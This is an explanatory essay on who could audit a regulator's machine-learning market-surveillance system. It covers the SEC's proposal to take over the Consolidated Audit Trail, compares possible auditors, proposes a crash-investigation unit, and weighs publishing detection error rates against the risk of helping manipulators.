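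The auditor can also look for the model's weaknesses without examining its internals, by testing it on a thousand variations of the missed case with different order sizes, delays and numbers of brokers. If the model flags 96% of the variations that go through one broker but only 12% of those that go through two, even with complete records, the regulator knows to search past trading for two-broker cases. The test doesn't show what in the network causes the misses.

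A repair is harder to trust without that understanding. Engineers could retrain the model on the missed case until the case's score rises from 0.62 to 0.90, but the model might only have learned to recognise that case. The auditor should keep half of the variations secret and test the new version on them. It should also replay several months of old trading through both versions, because retraining may have lowered the scores of cases that the system used to catch.

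## Who could audit the regulator's system

The auditor who investigates the crash needs the archived records, the saved models and the reviewers' log. In a national system, the regulator would hold all three. The same regulator that raised no alert would also decide what to preserve, whom to question and what to publish. Its staff could protect it without lying by stopping at the first plausible innocent explanation, and nobody outside would know what they had left untested.

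The United States may soon move closer to this arrangement, at least for the trading records.

### The proposal to take over the CAT

On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613, which makes the exchanges and FINRA run the CAT jointly. A new Rule 17a-26 would require them and the brokers to report to the SEC or an operator it chooses. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC's chairman wrote in an August letter, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), that the transition would probably last until late 2027.

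The main argument for the change is that nobody is clearly responsible for the CAT now. FINRA describes a committee on which major decisions need 19 of 28 votes. Four groups of commonly owned exchanges hold 21 of the votes, and as few as two groups can block a decision. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the brokers who handle off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of share trading. Eleven years after the first proposal for funding the CAT, the committee still has no permanent way to pay for it.

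SIFMA also argues that the SEC has little reason to limit what the CAT collects, because it benefits most from the system and effectively sets its requirements, but pays nothing. Brokers have no vote and, by SIFMA's estimate, bear at least 80% of the cost. SIFMA says the SEC would have a reason to ask for less if it had to justify the cost to Congress. SIFMA welcomed the November proposal.

The objections are mostly about money. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supports SEC control but wants secure funding first. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports that the SEC itself acknowledges the funding risk. If Congress provided $100 million for the CAT, which costs $147 million, the SEC would have to cut the system or take $47 million from its other work. Testing would be easy to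 cut, because nobody outside the SEC would notice the effect for years.

Because one agency controls the CAT, the system also depends on that agency's politics. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan to which Atkins contributed, called for abolishing the CAT, according to CNA. Atkins has chosen to keep it, but a later chairman might not. Better Markets (2026) points out that FINRA has retired its older order-tracking system, so regulators would have no backup if the CAT were abolished.

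### What outsiders would gain and lose

Government auditors would gain a clearer right to examine the CAT if the SEC owned it. FIA PTG, an association of trading firms, argued in *Making the Case for Congressional Oversight Over CAT Funding* (2023) that an SEC-owned CAT would be subject to oversight by the SEC's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

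The CAT would lose an outside supervisor, though, because the SEC now plays that role and couldn't credibly penalize itself for being late. In 2019 the SEC proposed making the exchanges and FINRA publish quarterly progress reports. It also proposed reducing the fees they could recover from brokers if they missed four deadlines, the last of which was the end of 2022. SIFMA says the SEC imposed such penalties in 2020, and that the exchanges and FINRA reported full implementation only in July 2024.

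The proposal would also change how the SEC judges data quality. The CAT now has error limits, called compliance thresholds, for individual firms and for the system as a whole. According to Katten, the new rule would replace them with a duty to correct mistakes and to have written policies for doing so, which firms would review at least once a year.

Suppose a broker gets 20,000 of its million reports wrong under a hypothetical error limit of 1%. Under the present approach the broker has failed, and anyone with the two numbers can see it. Under the new approach, it might comply fully if it had sensible policies and corrected all 20,000 errors. The new approach is stricter in one way, because a broker just under the limit would still have to fix its errors. But an outside auditor would lose a simple measure of whether the data were getting worse. The SEC could keep the benefits of both approaches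 by publishing error rates without using them to decide whether a broker complies.

Who could audit the system also depends on who has access to the data. FINRA wants the SEC to own all CAT data and handle requests for it from other agencies and from parties to lawsuits. SIFMA would let FINRA keep full access but limit an exchange that has hired FINRA as its regulator to data about its own market. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq and Cboe, which own several exchanges, want equal access. SIFMA's plan would reduce the risk of data theft, but it would also leave fewer bodies able to notice a missed case.

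### Comparing the possible auditors

In 2011 American bank supervisors issued guidance on the models banks use, which called for "effective challenge". By this they meant criticism from people with the right incentives, enough competence and the influence to get changes made. An auditor of a surveillance system needs the same three things, plus access to the records. These ratings are rough judgements:

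| Auditor | Access | Skill with market data | Independence | Power to force changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Full | Some | Partial | None |
| National audit office | Broad | Some | Strong | None |
| Legislature | Hearings and demands for documents | Little | Strong, but political | Budgets and laws |
| Court | What the parties submit | Little | Strong | Can cancel a decision |
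| Accident investigator | Broad, after a crash | High, if permanent | Strong | None |
| Outside researchers | What the regulator shares | High | Varies | None |

In 2009 the SEC's inspector general published a severe report on how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, even though the agency's own commissioners appoint the inspector general. The SEC had received six substantive complaints over 16 years, but its staff had never taken the basic step of checking with an outside party whether Madoff's trades existed. Madoff had already confessed, however, so the inspector general knew that the SEC had missed a fraud and only had to find out why. An audit after an unexplained market crash would be harder, because the agency could deny that there had been any manipulation to find.

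A national audit office is further removed from the regulator. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Its published checklist included responsibility, data, privacy and security. A checklist is a good way to discover that nobody approved a change of threshold, but it would not reveal that a model misses spoofing through two brokers. An audit office would therefore have to hire people who can run the seeded tests.

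Congress can cut the budget or change the law, but its members would probably learn about a fault only if someone else found it. Courts can cancel an agency's decision, but only if someone brings a case, and they mostly examine the agency's reasons. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the CAT, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC has since approved a two-year replacement that SIFMA calls essentially the same. If a court similarly found that a regulator had explained its surveillance badly, the regulator could improve the explanation without improving the surveillance.

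### An accident board for markets

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes of aircraft, trains and ships. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because its investigations often concerned the department's own agencies. The board determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it can't order them or punish anyone. The department has to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days.

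Two of the US National Transportation Safety Board's practices would suit the investigation of a market crash. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to an investigation but don't control its conclusions, and lawyers for victims can't take part. After a market crash, the regulator's engineers could likewise supply expertise without controlling the conclusions, since nobody else would know the system as well. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes.

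Market crashes are rare, so a board that investigated only crashes might wait years for its first case. The safety board investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, which gives its staff plenty of practice. A small permanent unit inside the national audit office would be more practical, because it could investigate ordinary missed cases between crashes. It could rehearse the replay on each case that came to light through a tip.

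### Researchers with partial access

Outsiders sometimes find what a regulator has missed. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar, although shares traded in eighths at the time. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC criticised FINRA's predecessor for failing to police those dealers properly.

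Christie and Schultz needed only the dealers' quotes, but someone looking for spoofing would need order histories that identify each customer, and a regulator can't give those to every economist who asks. Without access, even a well-informed critic can get basic facts wrong. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets said the CAT lets the SEC watch the whole market in real time. In fact, the CAT's linked order histories take six days to produce.

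A secure workspace is a reasonable compromise, because it could let researchers test a model without taking away the data. The SEC (2020) proposed that the exchanges and FINRA analyse much of the CAT's data inside such workspaces, take out only the minimum they needed and log every extraction. SIFMA wants the SEC to revive parts of that plan. Researchers should be able to publish without the regulator's approval, once someone independent has checked that the results don't identify traders.

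### Do regulators meet their own standards?

The 2011 guidance told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people validate them, monitor them in use and compare their predictions with what happened. It doesn't cover a securities regulator's surveillance system, but a bank that ran such a system without measuring how much manipulation it missed would have had trouble satisfying its supervisor.

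A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, set rules for federal agencies' own AI when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The rules include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. A regulator could argue that its alerts never meet this condition, because a person reviews each one before it acts. That argument would be weaker if language models closed most of the alerts.

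The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap, because market surveillance is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list does include some police uses, such as profiling individuals to detect crimes. The same software might therefore face the Act's stricter duties when it helps prosecutors find criminal suspects, but not when an administrative regulator uses it. None of the three sets of rules specifies a minimum recall.

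Regulators sometimes apply their standards to themselves. The Federal Reserve has a group that validates the models the Fed uses to test whether banks could survive a recession. The Fed's inspector general reviewed the group's work in 2015 and recommended, among other things, a more informative inventory of the models. The November proposal would apply certain clock rules to the exchanges and FINRA for the first time, according to Katten.

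Regulators do not always keep their own records properly. The SEC has fined financial firms heavily for failing to keep employees' messages, but in 2025 its inspector general reported that the SEC had lost nearly a year of text messages from the phone of its former chairman, Gary Gensler, through avoidable errors. Similar errors could cause a regulator to lose the only copy of a model it used on the day of a crash.

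### Publishing error rates

A regulator has a good reason to keep some test results secret. Suppose spoofing through two brokers earns a trader $100,000 and the penalty is $300,000. If she thinks the system catches 60% of such cases, her expected penalty is $180,000, and the scheme isn't worth it. If she reads that the system catches only 20%, her expected penalty drops to $60,000, and she can expect to profit.

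Secrecy only partly protects the system, because manipulators can run their own tests. A trader who tries a trick 20 times and hears nothing can be fairly confident that the chance of detection is below 14% each time. She can't be certain, since investigators may be watching her quietly. Even so, she has learned more about the system's detection rate than the investors on the other side of her trades can find out.

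The Federal Reserve long withheld details of the models it uses to stress-test banks, partly because banks might arrange their business to suit the models. After banks sued, it proposed in October 2025 to publish them. The banks had a strong argument because the test results determine how much capital they must hold. An alert from a manipulation-detection system has no such automatic effect, so traders have a weaker claim to see the system's formula.

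The regulator should publish how well the system works but withhold details that would help traders evade it. It can publish recall for broad groups, such as spoofing and marking the close, without giving the thresholds or the details of the test cases. It should give its auditor the full results immediately. If a test reveals a specific weakness, the regulator could have 90 days to repair it before the auditor publishes a description. Without a deadline, the regulator could keep an embarrassing weakness secret indefinitely.

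### Traders whom the system wrongly flags

In the example of a national market, the system raised 10,000 false alerts a day. Most of the traders flagged would never know, and an alert that a reviewer closes after 20 minutes does them little harm. A false alert does more harm when it has consequences beyond that review. A broker who receives questions about a customer may drop her, and a trader with several closed alerts may look suspicious to the next reviewer even if all of them were false.

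Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and demanded repayment with heavy penalties. Officials later reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. If alerts from a market surveillance system with a precision of 0.9% led directly to penalties, about 99% of those penalties would be wrong.

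Human review is therefore essential, but traders also need other protections. The regulator should not restrict anyone's trading solely because of a score. It should remove closed alerts from what reviewers see and keep them in a separate archive for auditors. Anyone it formally accuses should receive the order records, the version of the model that flagged them and any internal review that reached a different conclusion. Jane Street has spent more than a year seeking such documents from SEBI.

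More data can protect innocent traders. FINRA says the CAT's customer identifier has helped it explain trading that looked suspicious from account codes alone, so it could close the matter without questioning any firm. A privacy rule that removed the identifier would make some honest traders look more suspicious.

### Who should do what

No single auditor has access, skill, independence and power, so a country would have to divide the work:

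| Body | Duty | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Runs the system and keeps the logs | Each month: records received and missing, alerts raised and closed, faults |
| National audit office | Inserts secret artificial cases and samples unflagged trading | Each quarter: recall for broad kinds of manipulation |
| Exchanges and brokers | Keep their own surveillance and report what they find | Each year, through the audit office: cases that the national system missed |
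| Crash unit in the audit office | Takes over the inquiry after a crash | Basic facts within 30 days, a full report within a year |
| Legislature | Funds the auditors separately and holds a yearly hearing | The regulator's answer to each recommendation, within 90 days |
| Courts | Hear challenges from people the regulator accuses | Their judgments |

The regulator should log every change to a model, feature or threshold, with the name of the person who approved it and the reason. It should also log each reviewer's decision and each time someone extracts data. At the end of each day, it should send the audit office hashes of the logs, models and trading records, so that the office could detect any later alteration.

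The brokers' and exchanges' own records would provide a further check. Under the proposed American rule, they would have to keep what they report for at least three years, and Legis1 adds that firms would have to keep logs of their clock checks for the same period. An investigator could compare the regulator's copy with the originals and work out which clocks were wrong.

The crash unit should take over automatically, because a regulator given the choice would be least likely to call it in when it had the most to hide. A suitable trigger might be a 5% fall in a main share index within half an hour, which would have covered both the 2010 Flash Crash and the Swedish fall in 2022. The unit should also be able to start an inquiry itself, since manipulation of a single small share would not move the index that far. Once the unit took over, nobody at the regulator could delete records or retrain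 the models without first saving a copy.

Brokers and exchanges should advise on how the system collects data, but not on how it detects manipulation. SIFMA complains that the CAT's present advisory committee sees too little to give useful advice, and wants the committee's members to attend most meetings, though it would allow closed sessions for audit findings. A surveillance system's thresholds and test cases should also be discussed in closed sessions, because the system watches the committee members' own firms.

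The auditors should be funded from outside the regulator's budget. An amount equal to 2% of the CAT's annual cost, about $2.9 million, would pay for about a dozen specialists at $250,000 each. They could run the quarterly tests and direct borrowed staff after a crash, though they couldn't rebuild a national order book alone.

If the crash unit's members disagree about the cause, they should publish both views. The SEC's 2019 proposal for the CAT similarly required any exchange that didn't vote for a progress report to explain why in public. The report on the system's faults should also appear before any trial, without the suspect's name if necessary. Navinder Sarao was sentenced almost ten years after the Flash Crash, and a faulty feed or threshold shouldn't stay secret for that long.
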